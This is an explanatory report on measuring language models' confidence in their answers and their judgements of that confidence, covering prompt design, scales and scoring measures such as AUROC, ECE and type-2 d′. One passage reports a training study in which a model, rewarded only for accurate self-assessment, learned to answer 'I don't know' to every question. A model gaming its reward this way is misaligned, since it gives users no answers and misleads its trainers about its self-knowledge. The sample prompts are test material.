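# Measuring first-, second- and third-order self-reflection in frontier language models

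## What first-, second- and third-order judgements are

A large language model is a computer program trained on a large body of human writing to continue a text. Further training teaches it to answer questions. The model can also assess its own answers, and then assess those assessments. Researchers sort these replies into orders by what each one is about.

Suppose a tester asks a model when Spain and Portugal signed the Treaty of Tordesillas, their agreement to divide the lands their sailors were reaching overseas, and the model answers 1493. The tester asks how likely this answer is to be right, and the model gives a probability of 90 percent. The tester then asks whether 90 percent was appropriate. The model replies that it was too high, because the pope issued a ruling on the same lands in 1493 and the two events are easy to confuse.

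"1493" is a first-order judgement because it is about the world, and it is wrong because the treaty dates from 1494. "90 percent" is a second-order judgement because it is about the answer, and it is good to the extent that about nine in ten of the answers the model rates this highly are right. "Too high" is a third-order judgement because it is about the 90 percent, and it is right if the stated confidence was higher than the answer warranted. When a reply is hard to classify, it helps to ask whether a fact about the treaty, the answer or the confidence would make it false.

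A model can succeed at one order of judgement and fail at another. If it gets the year wrong but reports 10 percent confidence, it has failed the history question but judged its own answer well. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a test suite for the cognitive capabilities of language models, scores the two separately, so the score for self-reported confidence does not depend on whether the first answer was right.

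The higher the order of a judgement, the less a single question can show about whether it is correct. One question is enough to check a first-order answer, such as a date. A second-order judgement, such as "90 percent" confidence in that answer, is a probability, so one wrong answer does not refute it, and only a run of answers given at that confidence level can. Checking a third-order judgement, such as that the confidence was "too high", also requires a standard for how high the confidence should have been.

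Accuracy is the obvious standard for judging a stated confidence, but there are others. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) have a model write an answer, attach a confidence to each sentence, and then predict what share of those figures were faithful. A figure is faithful if it is close to the model's consistency, which is how reliably the same content comes back when the researchers sample the answer many times. The prediction is a third-order judgement, although they collect it to train the model rather than test it. Suppose a model produces 1493 in nine samples out of ten and states 90 percent confidence. If it later judges that figure "too high", it is wrong by the standard of consistency but may well be right by the standard of accuracy. So a third-order question has no definite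 right answer unless it specifies the standard.

### Where the count starts

Psychologists use the same numbering for human judgements. Recht, Jovanovic and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence at the limits of human nested cognition*, define each order above the first by the decision it is about. In their example, a student expects to do well in an exam but fails. More study would help, but the student also needs to work out why the confidence was misplaced, which is a third-order judgement. In principle there is no highest order, and their volunteers managed fourth-order judgements.

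Zheng, Recht and Rahnev (2023), in *Common computations for metacognition and meta-metacognition*, call the same three orders Type-1, Type-2 and Type-3. In their procedure, a participant who has no idea of the answer and reports low confidence can then be quite certain that "low" was the appropriate rating, so high certainty at third order is compatible with a pure guess at first order.

This report counts the answer itself as first-order. Some prompts for language models instead use "first-order" for the first reflection on the answer, so their numbers are one lower than those used here. Similarly, in some research on human memory, a "second-order judgement" can mean confidence in one's own prediction of what one will recall, which this report would call third-order.

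| Reply | Order here | "Type" numbering | Prompts that number only the reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1493" | first | Type-1 | no number |
| "90 percent likely to be right" | second | Type-2 | first-order |
| "90 percent was too high" | third | Type-3 | second-order |

*AwarenessBench* uses "second-order metacognition" to mean confidence in one's answer. This belongs in the middle row, although the term could suggest metacognition about metacognition.

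### Monitoring and control

Metacognition is the general term for monitoring one's own thinking and using the result to control what one does. The developmental psychologist John Flavell presented it in 1979 as a new area of inquiry. He included both what people know about their own minds and the experiences they have while thinking, such as suddenly feeling that they have not understood something.

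Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, split thinking into an object level, which does the task, and a meta level, which holds a model of the object level. The meta level receives information about the task through monitoring, and starts, continues, changes or stops the work through control. They note that the scheme can extend to more than two levels, though they did not need a third.

One of their results shows why it is useful to measure monitoring and control separately. They told college students to keep studying each item until they were sure they would recall it on a test. The students later recalled 49 percent of the items. They may have misjudged how well they had learned the items, which would be a failure of monitoring, or they may have sensed that they were not ready and stopped anyway, which would be a failure of control. The recall score alone is not enough to tell which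 happened.

When a language model says it is 90 percent confident in an answer, that is a monitoring report. Declining to answer, looking the date up or trying again would be control. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), reports that information which predicts a model's success is often present inside the model but does not change its behaviour, so a model can have the basis for monitoring without control. Monitoring can also happen before the model answers. "Could you answer a question about this treaty?" calls for a second-order judgement that Nelson and Narens would call prospective, while a confidence rating given after answering is retrospective.

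### Sensitivity, confidence bias and calibration

A set of confidence ratings can be good in one respect and poor in another, and the terms used to describe this are confusing. Readers need the ideas from the start, but the formulas can come later.

Metacognitive sensitivity is how well confidence in one's answers separates the right ones from the wrong ones. A model that gives 60 percent confidence to every right answer and 55 percent to every wrong one has perfect sensitivity. Although the gap is small, anyone who knew about it could use the model's confidence to identify every error.

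Confidence bias is a general tendency to report high or low confidence, whatever the answer. If the same model added 35 points to every confidence rating, it would report 95 and 90 percent, which would raise its bias but leave its sensitivity unchanged. People carry this tendency from task to task. *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* compared people's average confidence on tests of memory, general knowledge, visual perception and executive function. Those who were more confident on one task tended to be more confident on the others, though the correlations were modest, from 0.21 to 0.39.

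Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of right answers. If a model gives 80 percent confidence to a hundred answers and about eighty of them are right, it is well calibrated at that level. A model that gets 70 percent of questions right and gives each answer 70 percent confidence has perfect calibration but no sensitivity, so its ratings can't help anyone decide which answers to double-check. The model with the 60s and 55s is sensitive but poorly calibrated.

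Usage varies between authors. Fleming (2024), in *Metacognition and Confidence*, treats bias, calibration and overconfidence as names for one thing, the level of confidence relative to performance. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, a study of language models' confidence judgements, calls calibration "absolute" accuracy and contrasts it with "relative" accuracy, which corresponds to sensitivity. Separating bias from calibration is useful in practice because a model that is right 95 percent of the time and always reports 95 percent confidence is biased towards high confidence without being overconfident.

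### Why convincing reflection needs a check

In human writing, people often doubt themselves, admit mistakes and explain how they made them. A model that has learned to continue such writing can produce "I may have confused the treaty with the papal ruling" because similar sentences often follow a doubtful date, whether or not anything inside the model registered that the date was doubtful. Later training reinforces this tendency by rewarding the model for playing a helpful and suitably modest assistant.

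Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that first-order and second-order processes can produce identical self-reports. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of a model's activations (the numbers the network computes as it runs) passes some threshold. The rule could detect tampering reliably without representing the system's state as a state, just as a smoke alarm detects smoke without having a thought about it. They therefore reserve "introspection", in the strong sense, for cases that involve both a second-order process and privileged access, which means information that an outside observer with the same text would lack.

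In this report, the order of a judgement depends on what the reply is about, whereas their "second-order" describes the mechanism that produces the judgement. "I am 90 percent sure" is therefore a second-order judgement, even if an entirely first-order mechanism produced it.

People's judgements about themselves deserve some of the same suspicion. Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Metacognition* notes that when people reason in a hurry, the ease with which they reach an answer creates an illusion that it is correct. Nelson and Narens treat people's reports about their own minds as data to be explained. They compare the researcher to a specialist in optics who studies a telescope's distortions as well as its valid output, whereas an early astronomer would simply have trusted the view.

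A language model's reply is evidence of self-knowledge only to the extent that something outside the reply could contradict it. A tester can check "90 percent" against an answer key over many questions, and can check "too high" once there is a standard. The story about the papal ruling is plausible, and might even be true of what went on in the model, but the reply gives the tester nothing to compare it with.

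A model's verdicts on its own confidence must vary with the cases, as well as being checkable and correct. Otherwise, a model that is usually overconfident could say "too high" after every answer and be right most of the time without any monitoring. Good confidence ratings can also have more than one source. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) examined models that researchers had trained to predict their own accuracy, and found two processes. One uses how concentrated the model's beliefs are over the possible answers. The other uses what was learned in training about the model's track record on particular topics, which an outsider could also learn by watching it, and does not easily carry over to other types of question. The paper calls these first-person and third-person metacognition, but both produce second-order judgements, because the names don't refer to order.

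### Order, length and number of rounds

Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer, with an occasional "Wait" or "Hmm". *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior* (2026) traces the appearance of "Wait" through the internal activity of such models and describes a progression from hidden monitoring to open self-reflection. This account of the mechanism may be right, but "Wait" can introduce judgements of different orders. "Wait, the papal ruling came first" is first-order because it corrects a claim about the fifteenth century, while "Wait, I am probably wrong about this" is second-order. Even ten pages of reasoning can be entirely first-order if they discuss only the historical events.

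Longer reasoning does not necessarily improve the second-order judgement that follows it. Liu and colleagues' survey describes work by Sha and co-workers in which long reasoning traces raised performance but made accurate self-assessment harder. Sha and co-workers used only digit-manipulation tasks, so the result may not apply widely.

Rounds of revision are also distinct from orders of judgement. In each round, the model typically drafts an answer, criticises the draft and rewrites it. *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an average gain of about 20 percentage points over seven tasks for Self-Refine, one such method. The gain varied widely by task, and the benefit of these methods depends partly on whether something external can verify the errors. More rounds can also fail to correct errors. *Instruct-of-Reflection* (2025) reports that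 some models made corrections that were close to random, while others persisted in their errors.

The loop of critique and revision can run ten times without rising above second order, because each critique is about the latest draft and each rewrite is a new first-order answer. To reach the third order, the model would have to judge whether its previous critique was sound. Liu and colleagues observe in their survey that people often use "metacognition" loosely to mean plain reflection and revision. They also list the ability to assess one's own confidence judgements as something nobody has yet studied in language models, although the faithfulness predictions they collect for training come very close to it.

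Eloquence is easy to mistake for depth. When prompted to assess its own answer, a model may write a graceful paragraph about the limits of machine knowledge and the need for humility. If that paragraph would fit any answer equally well, it contains no judgement of the answer the model gave. A reply as short as "90 was too high" is a third-order judgement if 90 was the model's earlier rating of its confidence in its answer.

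## Choosing the questions and wording the prompts

A tester has to choose the first-order questions first, because the model will later judge its own answers to them. Each question needs one short answer that graders can check against an answer key, as in "In what year did Spain and Portugal sign the Treaty of Tordesillas?" Asking "Why did they sign it?" would not work, because two graders could disagree about a reply, and their disagreement would look like a failure of the model to judge itself.

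Ready-made question sets include *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a cleaned collection of short factual questions. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) also includes a set whose questions each have a single answer that appears in Wikipedia, and it keeps only questions that models still found hard. Web search and other tools should be off, because models with tools answer almost every *SimpleQA Verified* question correctly, which leaves them hardly any errors to detect.

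The model has to get enough questions wrong as well as right. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models 99 usable trivia questions, and Claude Sonnet 5 missed only eight. AUROC, a common score for sensitivity, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. With eight errors, each accounts for an eighth of the score, so a change in the confidence rating for one wrong answer could shift AUROC by as much as 0.125.

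Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, avoided lopsided sets by choosing subsets in which neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65 percent. This works for measuring sensitivity but can distort measured calibration. If a model gives 90 percent confidence to 1,000 answers and 900 are right, it is perfectly calibrated. But if the tester keeps all 100 errors and only 186 of the right answers, accuracy falls to 65 percent and the same model looks badly overconfident. A safer method is to pilot each model on one batch of questions, find a kind it often gets wrong, and test it on fresh questions of that kind without discarding any.

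### Before the answer, after it or in a separate conversation

A model's confidence before it answers is about something different from its confidence afterwards. *CALIBER* (2026), a method for training models to state both, treats the first as an estimate of whether the model can solve the question and the second as an estimate of whether the answer it gave is right. A model that gets a certain kind of sum right nine times out of ten, but makes a mistake it can spot this time, could reasonably report 90 percent beforehand and 10 percent afterwards.

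Asking for the model's judgement before it answers prevents the answer from influencing that judgement, in principle. Kale's prompt includes an instruction not to solve the problem, but a reasoning model may solve it anyway before giving a number.

Kale asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both before and after they answered. On mathematics, Claude's AUROC rose from 0.50, which is chance, to 0.79. On logic it fell from 0.77 to 0.70, and GPT-5.4 gained no more than 0.04 on any subject, so only Claude's gain in mathematics is clearly larger than the noise. The prompts also differed in wording. Before the answer, Kale told the model to think briefly about the number of steps and the ways it might fail, but afterwards asked only for a probability. A tester who wants to measure the effect of timing should keep everything else the same.

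*Beyond Calibration* (2026) follows the same sequence of confidence, answer and confidence again, and doesn't mention confidence in the prompt for the answer. Many testers instead ask for the answer and the confidence in one reply. That saves a call, but asking for a rating in the same prompt may affect the answer. The two methods can also give different confidence ratings. DeepSeek Flash, the other model that Meyer and colleagues tested, was right on 91 percent of their questions. The confidence it gave along with its answers was off by about 3 points on average. When they asked about the same answers in a second call, its average confidence was only 78 percent.

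If a model rates its answer later in the same conversation, it sees the answer as something it has already said. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six models a multiple-choice question with an answer, placed either in the model's own earlier message or in the user's. The models were more confident in the same answer when it appeared as their own, by an average of 18 points on a percentage scale and 27 points when they chose among verbal labels. The researchers planted each of the four options in turn, so the models had not chosen most of the answers they rated. The bias may be larger or smaller for answers a model reached by itself. All six models are freely downloadable, so the size of the effect in the leading commercial models is also uncertain.

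Asking in the same conversation can still be useful. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) examined models' internal activity and found that they form a representation of confidence while answering, before anyone requests a rating. The model can draw on that representation if the question comes straight afterwards. In a new conversation, the model reads its answer as quoted text, usually without the reasoning behind it, and may judge it differently.

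*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses a fresh prompt that shows the question and tells the model that it gave this answer before. This removes the rest of the conversation but keeps the claim of ownership. A tester could instead present the answer as somebody else's, which should reduce overconfidence, but the model's rating would then be evidence of what it knows about the subject of the question, not of what it knows about itself. It is worth running both versions on the same answers and reporting the difference in ratings.

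### Yes or no, four points, 0–100 or a forced choice

A yes/no question is hard to misunderstand. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) uses one to compare models because models from different companies use graded scales differently, so an 80 from one may not mean the same as an 80 from another. But "yes" can mean anything from a hunch to near certainty, and if a model says yes to almost everything, the tester has very few noes to study.

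A 0–100 scale is much less precise than it looks. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models questions about general knowledge, arithmetic and common misconceptions, and the ratings clustered on a few round numbers. Each model's three most common ratings made up between 78 and 92 percent of its total. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 on 68 percent of the questions, and was right on 79 percent of those. No model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values.

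They then varied the scale while keeping the questions the same. Every model did best on a scale from 0 to 20. GPT-5.2's metacognitive efficiency, which is its sensitivity relative to what its accuracy would allow, rose from 0.92 on the 0–100 scale to 0.95, and LLaMA-4-Maverick's rose from 0.82 to 0.89. A 0–5 scale gave the lowest sensitivity in every model. Unusual ranges also caused problems. On a scale from 60 to 100, the models' ratings still clustered towards the top, and GPT-5.2's efficiency fell to 0.69. On a scale from 3 to 38, one model went outside the range in 21 percent of its replies.

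The bunching is hard to dispute, but the advantage of 0–20 is less certain. Dai and Wang measured sensitivity by splitting the ratings into high and low at 90 or 95 percent of the scale. On 0–5, only a 5 is above either cutoff, but on 0–20, both 19 and 20 are above the 90 percent cutoff. Part of the difference between scales may come from where the cutoff falls among the available ratings. Still, calibration also improved on 0–20, and the scale takes no extra work to adopt, so it is a sensible default.

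Psychologists often use a four-point scale with people. It is coarser than any scale Dai and Wang tried, and their results for 0–5 suggest that it would lose information about models, so the main reason to use it is to match human data. Verbal labels are another option if each has a stated meaning. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* offers ten, and defines "likely", for example, as a probability of 60 to 70 percent. Without such definitions, a tester would have to guess what the words stand for to calculate calibration.

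In a forced choice, the model makes a decision instead of giving a rating. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) had 20 models answer each question, keep or withdraw the answer, and then bet or decline to bet that it was right. In a separate task, the models first chose whether to answer directly for full credit, take a hint for half credit or decline for quarter credit.

Such choices involve control as well as monitoring, and they depend on the payoffs. Under Cacioli's rules, a model should decline only if its chance of being right is below a quarter, and should take a hint only if that chance is below a half, even if the hint guarantees the right answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered directly 98.6 percent of the time. That was the right policy if its chance of being right was above a half on nearly every question, and its score of 0.91 out of 1 suggests that it mostly was.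 The high rate of direct answers therefore need not reflect blind confidence. Testers can learn from such choices only if the best choice varies across questions.

### Asking about effort or difficulty

Confidence may not be the best predictor of a model's errors. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 38 kinds of task and had them rate themselves afterwards, from 1 to 10, on confidence and six other things, including the effort the task took and their ability to do it. The researchers treated a low effort rating as a prediction of success.

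The best single rating usually had a higher AUROC than confidence. The average gain on standard tasks was about 0.10 for commercial models and 0.08 for open ones, and on hard tasks it was 0.07 and 0.09. These figures slightly overstate the advantage, because the researchers picked the best of seven ratings after seeing the results, and one of the seven will sometimes win by chance. But if the wins were due to chance alone, they would have been spread more evenly across the ratings, and most went to effort or ability.

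Asking about effort worked best on tasks that required reasoning, while asking about confidence or ability worked best on recall. This makes sense because a long calculation has more steps where a mistake can happen, whereas a wrong date can come to mind as easily as a right one. Thinking about effort beforehand also helped models decide which questions to skip. On the hard tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right on 32 percent of the questions it chose to answer, compared with 35 percent when it first reflected on its confidence and 39 percent when it first reflected on effort.

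However, effort ratings can't replace confidence ratings in a test of all three orders. No answer key shows how much effort a question took, so there is no way to tell whether an effort rating of 7 was too high, and no standard for judging the answer to the third-order question. A difficulty rating describes the question, so a model can get it right without knowing anything about its own answer. Either rating is useful as an extra, preferably collected in a separate conversation so that it doesn't influence the confidence rating.

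### Asking "do you know?" independently of the answer

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) put each trivia question to a model in two separate conversations. One prompt asks for the answer in keywords. The other asks whether the model knows the answer, and tells it to return "Yes" if it is sure and "No" otherwise. The model does not see its answer when it judges itself, so the judgement can't simply be an endorsement of that answer. However, the judgement then concerns the question in general and not a particular answer, much like confidence stated before answering.

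The researchers' main score, d′type2, measures how much more likely a model is to answer yes for questions it gets right than for questions it gets wrong. A score of 0 is chance level, and they regard 1 as moderate. They also report raw agreement, the share of questions on which the model's yes or no matched the outcome. The table gives results for three commercial models and for two small open ones, before and after training.

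| Model | Right answers | "Yes" replies | Raw agreement | d′type2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85.2% | 92.6% | 84.7% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.7% | 96.3% | 90.7% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.2% | 82.2% | 81.9% | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, before | 42.9% | 53.8% | 53.3% | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, after | 41.9% | 37.9% | 68.9% | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, before | 35.7% | 18.2% | 62.7% | 0.29 |
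| Qwen2.5 3B, after | 51.2% | 51.4% | 69.6% | 1.02 |

Raw agreement is a poor guide. Gemini 3 Flash has the highest figure, 90.7 percent, but it would have scored 92.7 percent by always saying yes, because it gets that many questions right. Always saying yes would also have raised agreement for the other two commercial models while eliminating their sensitivity.

To train the small models, Park and colleagues made 32 slightly altered copies of a model, scored each copy on both prompts and shifted the model's weights towards the better copies. They repeated this 750 times. A copy earned one point for a right answer and another if its yes-or-no self-assessment matched the outcome. The point for a right answer was essential, because when they rewarded only the match, using the same training settings, the model learned to reply "I don't know" to every direct question, so "No" was always an accurate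 self-assessment.

The smaller model gives the cleanest result, because its sensitivity rose from 0.20 to 0.93 while its accuracy hardly changed. The 3B model's accuracy went up by 15 points, so its answers changed along with its judgements of them. To check that the smaller model was not just recognising familiar topics, the researchers taught it facts about invented events and then trained it on the paired prompts with ordinary trivia. Its sensitivity on the invented facts rose from 0.20 to 0.65, although it had never practised judging whether it knew them, so the improvement extends to new knowledge but is smaller there.

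### A complete set of prompts

The prompts below use one question to test all three orders of self-reflection. The tester enters each prompt in a new conversation, replacing the example answer, 1493, and the example rating, 18, with the model's actual answer and rating.

The first-order prompt asks for a best guess, because a model that declines to answer leaves nothing to judge:

> Question: In what year did Spain and Portugal sign the Treaty of Tordesillas?
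>
> Give your single best answer, even if you are unsure. Reply with one line and nothing else:
>
> Answer: [year]

The second-order prompt uses the 0–20 scale and gives each step a meaning, so that the tester can compare ratings with actual accuracy:

> Question: In what year did Spain and Portugal sign the Treaty of Tordesillas?
>
> You gave this answer earlier: 1493
>
> How likely is it that this answer is correct? Use a whole number from 0 to 20. 0 means certainly wrong, 20 means certainly right, and each step is worth 5 percentage points. Reply with one line and nothing else:
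>
> Confidence: [number]

The third-order prompt has to state a standard, which here is accuracy:

> Question: In what year did Spain and Portugal sign the Treaty of Tordesillas?
>
> You gave this answer earlier: 1493
>
> You then rated your confidence in it as 18 out of 20, which means 90 percent.
>
> Judge the confidence, not the answer. Imagine 100 answers for which your grounds were as good as they were for this one. If 85 to 95 of them would be right, your confidence was appropriate. If fewer would be right, it was too high. If more would be right, it was too low. Reply with one line and nothing else:
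>
> Verdict: [TOO HIGH, APPROPRIATE or TOO LOW]

The band in the last prompt moves with the rating and always extends five points either side. For a rating of 19 or 20, "too low" can never be correct, because the band already reaches 100 right answers out of 100. Models tend to give ratings near the top of the scale, so this will affect many items unless the questions are hard enough to produce lower ratings. Asking how sure the model is of its verdict would be a fourth-order question.

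Two variants are useful. To measure the model's confidence before it answers, the tester removes the answer from the second prompt, asks the model how likely it would be to answer correctly, and tells it not to answer now. To measure the ownership bias, the tester replaces "You gave this answer earlier" with "Another person gave this answer".

The prompts fix the reply format because models otherwise vary it. In pilot runs without an instruction to give a whole number, about 8 percent of the replies that Dai and Wang collected contained decimals or ranges such as "85–90". Software that accepts loosely formatted replies can misread them. Kale's program takes the first percentage it finds, so it would record "I can't be 100% sure, perhaps 60%" as 100. It is better to reject replies that break the format and to report how many there were.

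### Settings to record

The exact model version matters because companies sometimes update models without changing their names. Park and colleagues list dated versions of GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which others can look up. For Google's model they list only "gemini-3-flash-preview", a name that could later refer to a different model.

Temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is. Testers often set it to zero to make replies repeatable, but not every provider allows this. Meyer and colleagues accessed Claude Sonnet 5 through a service that rejected any temperature setting, so they used the default and reported doing so. Testers should also record whether reasoning was on for each prompt, because a model that reasons while rating its answer has a second chance to work on the question.

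Each rating needs several repeats. Cacioli put every item to every model once, and acknowledges that some of the apparent differences between domains may be noise. Repeating the first-order question is less informative than it seems, because models repeat their mistakes. In the study by Meyer and colleagues, DeepSeek Flash repeated four of its nine errors in all three further attempts.

Paraphrasing a question shows how much the result depends on its wording. Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and asked for confidence again, once in different words and once reversed, as the probability of being wrong. Ratings moved by 4 to 8 points on average, and for 4 to 9 percent of the answers they crossed an 80 percent cut-off. Any test should include at least one paraphrase and one reversed question, particularly if someone will use a cut-off to decide which answers to trust.

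### How mistakes appear in the data

An error in the answer key looks like overconfidence, because the model is confident and right but gets marked wrong. The key that Meyer and colleagues used listed the tennis player Jimmy Connors as having won ten Grand Slam titles, so the correct answer, eight, was marked wrong. They checked by hand every answer marked wrong and removed one disputed question, which raised DeepSeek Flash's accuracy from 86 to 91 percent. They did not check the answers marked right, some of which may have matched the key by accident. If there is little time for checking, it makes sense to start with the answers marked wrong that had the highest confidence.

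Blanket replies are easy to miss in an average. Five of Cacioli's 20 models kept nearly all their answers, right or wrong. DeepSeek R1 withdrew between 91 and 99 percent of its answers on five tasks, although it scored 100 percent on four of them. Comparing the rate of "keep" or "yes" for right answers with the rate for wrong answers reveals such patterns.

Other mistakes have their own signs:

| Mistake | What appears in the data |
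|---|---|
| The questions are too easy | Sensitivity changes sharply when the tester removes a single error |
| Search or other tools were on | Accuracy is far above the model's published score without tools |
| The scale is too fine | Ratings pile up on 90, 95 and 100, with gaps between them |
| The range is unusual | Some ratings fall outside it |
| The model solved the problem when asked for confidence beforehand | Earlier and later ratings are almost identical, and the earlier ones took many words of reasoning |
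| The model took the third-order prompt as another chance to judge the answer | The verdict stays the same when the tester replaces 18 with 6 |
| The model has one stock verdict on its own confidence | "Too high" appears about as often for well-judged ratings as for inflated ones |

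## Scoring a model's judgement of its own answers

After the test, the tester has a right-or-wrong mark for each answer and the model's confidence in that answer. There are many ways to turn these pairs into a score, and two reasonable ones can rank the same models in opposite order.

### Two models, 200 questions

In this invented example, models A and B answer the same 200 questions and report high or low confidence in each answer.

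| | A, right answers | A, wrong answers | B, right answers | B, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 112 | 24 | 171 | 16 |
| Low confidence | 28 | 36 | 9 | 4 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 180 | 20 |

The simplest score is raw agreement, which Park and colleagues also reported. A was confident in 112 right answers and unsure of 36 wrong ones, so its agreement is 148 out of 200, or 74 percent. B's agreement is 175 out of 200, or 87.5 percent. On this score, B appears to judge its own answers better.

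Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, start instead from two rates that keep right and wrong answers apart:

> Type-2 hit rate (H2) = high-confidence right answers ÷ all right answers
>
> Type-2 false-alarm rate (FA2) = high-confidence wrong answers ÷ all wrong answers

A has a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.40. B's rates are 0.95 and 0.80, so B was highly confident in four out of five of its mistakes.

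AUROC combines the two rates. To calculate it, the tester pairs every right answer with every wrong one:

> AUROC = (pairs in which the right answer got higher confidence + half of the tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

A has 140 × 60 = 8,400 pairs. The right answer got higher confidence in 4,032 of them and tied in 3,696, so A's AUROC is 0.70. B has 3,600 pairs. The right answer got higher confidence in 684 and tied in 2,772, so B's AUROC is 0.575, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance. With only two confidence levels, AUROC equals (1 + H2 − FA2) ÷ 2.

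The two scores disagree because they give different weight to the wrong answers. If p is the share of answers that are right, then:

> Agreement = p × H2 + (1 − p) × (1 − FA2)

For B, p is 0.9, so nine tenths of its agreement score depends on right answers, where it only has to report high confidence. Its poor record on wrong answers affects only the remaining tenth. AUROC gives right and wrong answers equal weight, and with two confidence levels it equals the agreement a model would have if half its answers were right. If B had reported high confidence every time, its agreement would have risen to 90 percent, while A would have reached only 70 percent. Gemini 3 Flash would also have had higher agreement on the trivia questions if it had always reported high confidence.

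Suppose someone double-checks every low-confidence answer. With A, they check 64 answers and catch 36 of the 60 errors. With B, they check 13 answers and catch 4 of the 20. A's confidence is much more useful for finding mistakes, but 24 errors remain in A's answers and only 16 in B's, so B may still be the better model to use.

B's AUROC is also based on only 20 errors, so the 0.125 gap between the two models is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.01 to 0.24.

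### Scores that use the stated probability

Confidence ratings of "high" and "low" are enough to calculate AUROC, but measuring calibration requires a number for each rating, such as 90 percent for "high" and 50 percent for "low".

Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The tester sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, finds the gap in each group, and weights it by the number of answers in the group:

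> ECE = Σ (n_j ÷ N) × |accuracy_j − confidence_j|

Here n_j is the number of answers in group j and N is the total. Of A's answers at 90 percent confidence, 82 percent were right, and of those at 50 percent confidence, 44 percent were right, so its ECE is 0.072. In B's two groups, 91 and 69 percent of answers were right, and its ECE is 0.026. B's confidence is therefore closer to its actual accuracy on average, although it does little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

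ECE depends on how answers are grouped, because overconfidence on some answers can cancel out underconfidence on others in the same group. Small tests also inflate ECE. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 90 percent confidence to 20 answers, its accuracy on them will, by chance, differ from 90 percent by an average of about 5 points, and ECE counts the gap as error in either direction.

The Brier score avoids grouping. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability f and the outcome c, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

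> Brier score = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (f_i − c_i)²

Lower is better, and a model that always says 50 percent gets 0.25. A scores 0.183 and B scores 0.090, so B wins again. Fleming and Lau describe a way to split the score that shows why:

> Brier score = outcome variance + calibration error − resolution

Outcome variance is p × (1 − p), where p is the share of answers that are right, so it depends only on accuracy. Calibration error is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. Resolution is how far accuracy at each confidence level differs from overall accuracy, so it is higher when confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

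| | Outcome variance | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.210 | 0.005 | 0.032 | 0.183 |
| Model B | 0.090 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.090 |

Almost all of B's advantage comes from answering more questions correctly. A's resolution is about ten times as high as B's. A Brier score reported without its parts therefore shows very little about whether a model can judge its own answers.

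### Type-2 d′ and its assumptions

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of how an observer tells two kinds of thing apart when the evidence is noisy. Its main measure of sensitivity is d′ (pronounced "d prime"). Type-2 d′ applies the idea to telling one's own right answers from one's wrong ones:

> Type-2 d′ = z(H2) − z(FA2)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Type-2 d′ is 1.09 for A and 0.80 for B, which ranks A above B, as AUROC does.

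The formula is meant to produce a score that doesn't depend on how readily a model says "high". This works only if the evidence behind right answers and the evidence behind wrong answers form two bell curves of equal width. Fleming and Lau cite a proof by Galvin and co-workers that this is impossible in a two-choice task if the evidence for the two options also forms bell curves of equal width, as researchers usually assume.

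To see why, we can picture the evidence as a point on a line with a cut-off in the middle. The observer gives one answer if the point falls left of the cut-off and the other if it falls right, and is more confident the further the point is from the cut-off. Confidence can't go below zero, so its distributions for right and wrong answers are both bell curves with one side sliced off. Wrong answers cluster near the cut-off, while right answers spread much further out.

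How much evidence a subject requires before it says "high" can have a large effect on the score. An ideal observer is a simulated subject that uses all the evidence behind its answer when it judges that answer. If an ideal observer gets 84 percent of questions right and says "high" whenever the evidence is at least half a standard deviation from the cut-off, its type-2 d′ is 1.12. With the same evidence, requiring one and a half standard deviations raises its type-2 d′ to 1.42.

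Open questions have no such cut-off, so the shape of the distributions has to come from data. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) tested four small open models on trivia questions and took the average probability of the words in each answer as the model's confidence. If the two distributions are bell curves, plotting z(H2) against z(FA2) for many thresholds gives a straight line, and if they are also equally wide, its slope is 1. The lines were almost straight, but their slopes ranged from 0.78 for a Mistral model to 1.18 for a Llama model. Bell curves therefore described the distributions well, but the assumption of equal width did not hold. Confidence that models state in words may behave differently.

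The improvement Park and colleagues found in their small models does not depend on the doubtful assumption, because they also calculated AUROC from a continuous measure of confidence, and all the trained models reached about 0.75. Their comparison of commercial models is less secure, since part of the difference in type-2 d′ could come from how readily each model said "yes".

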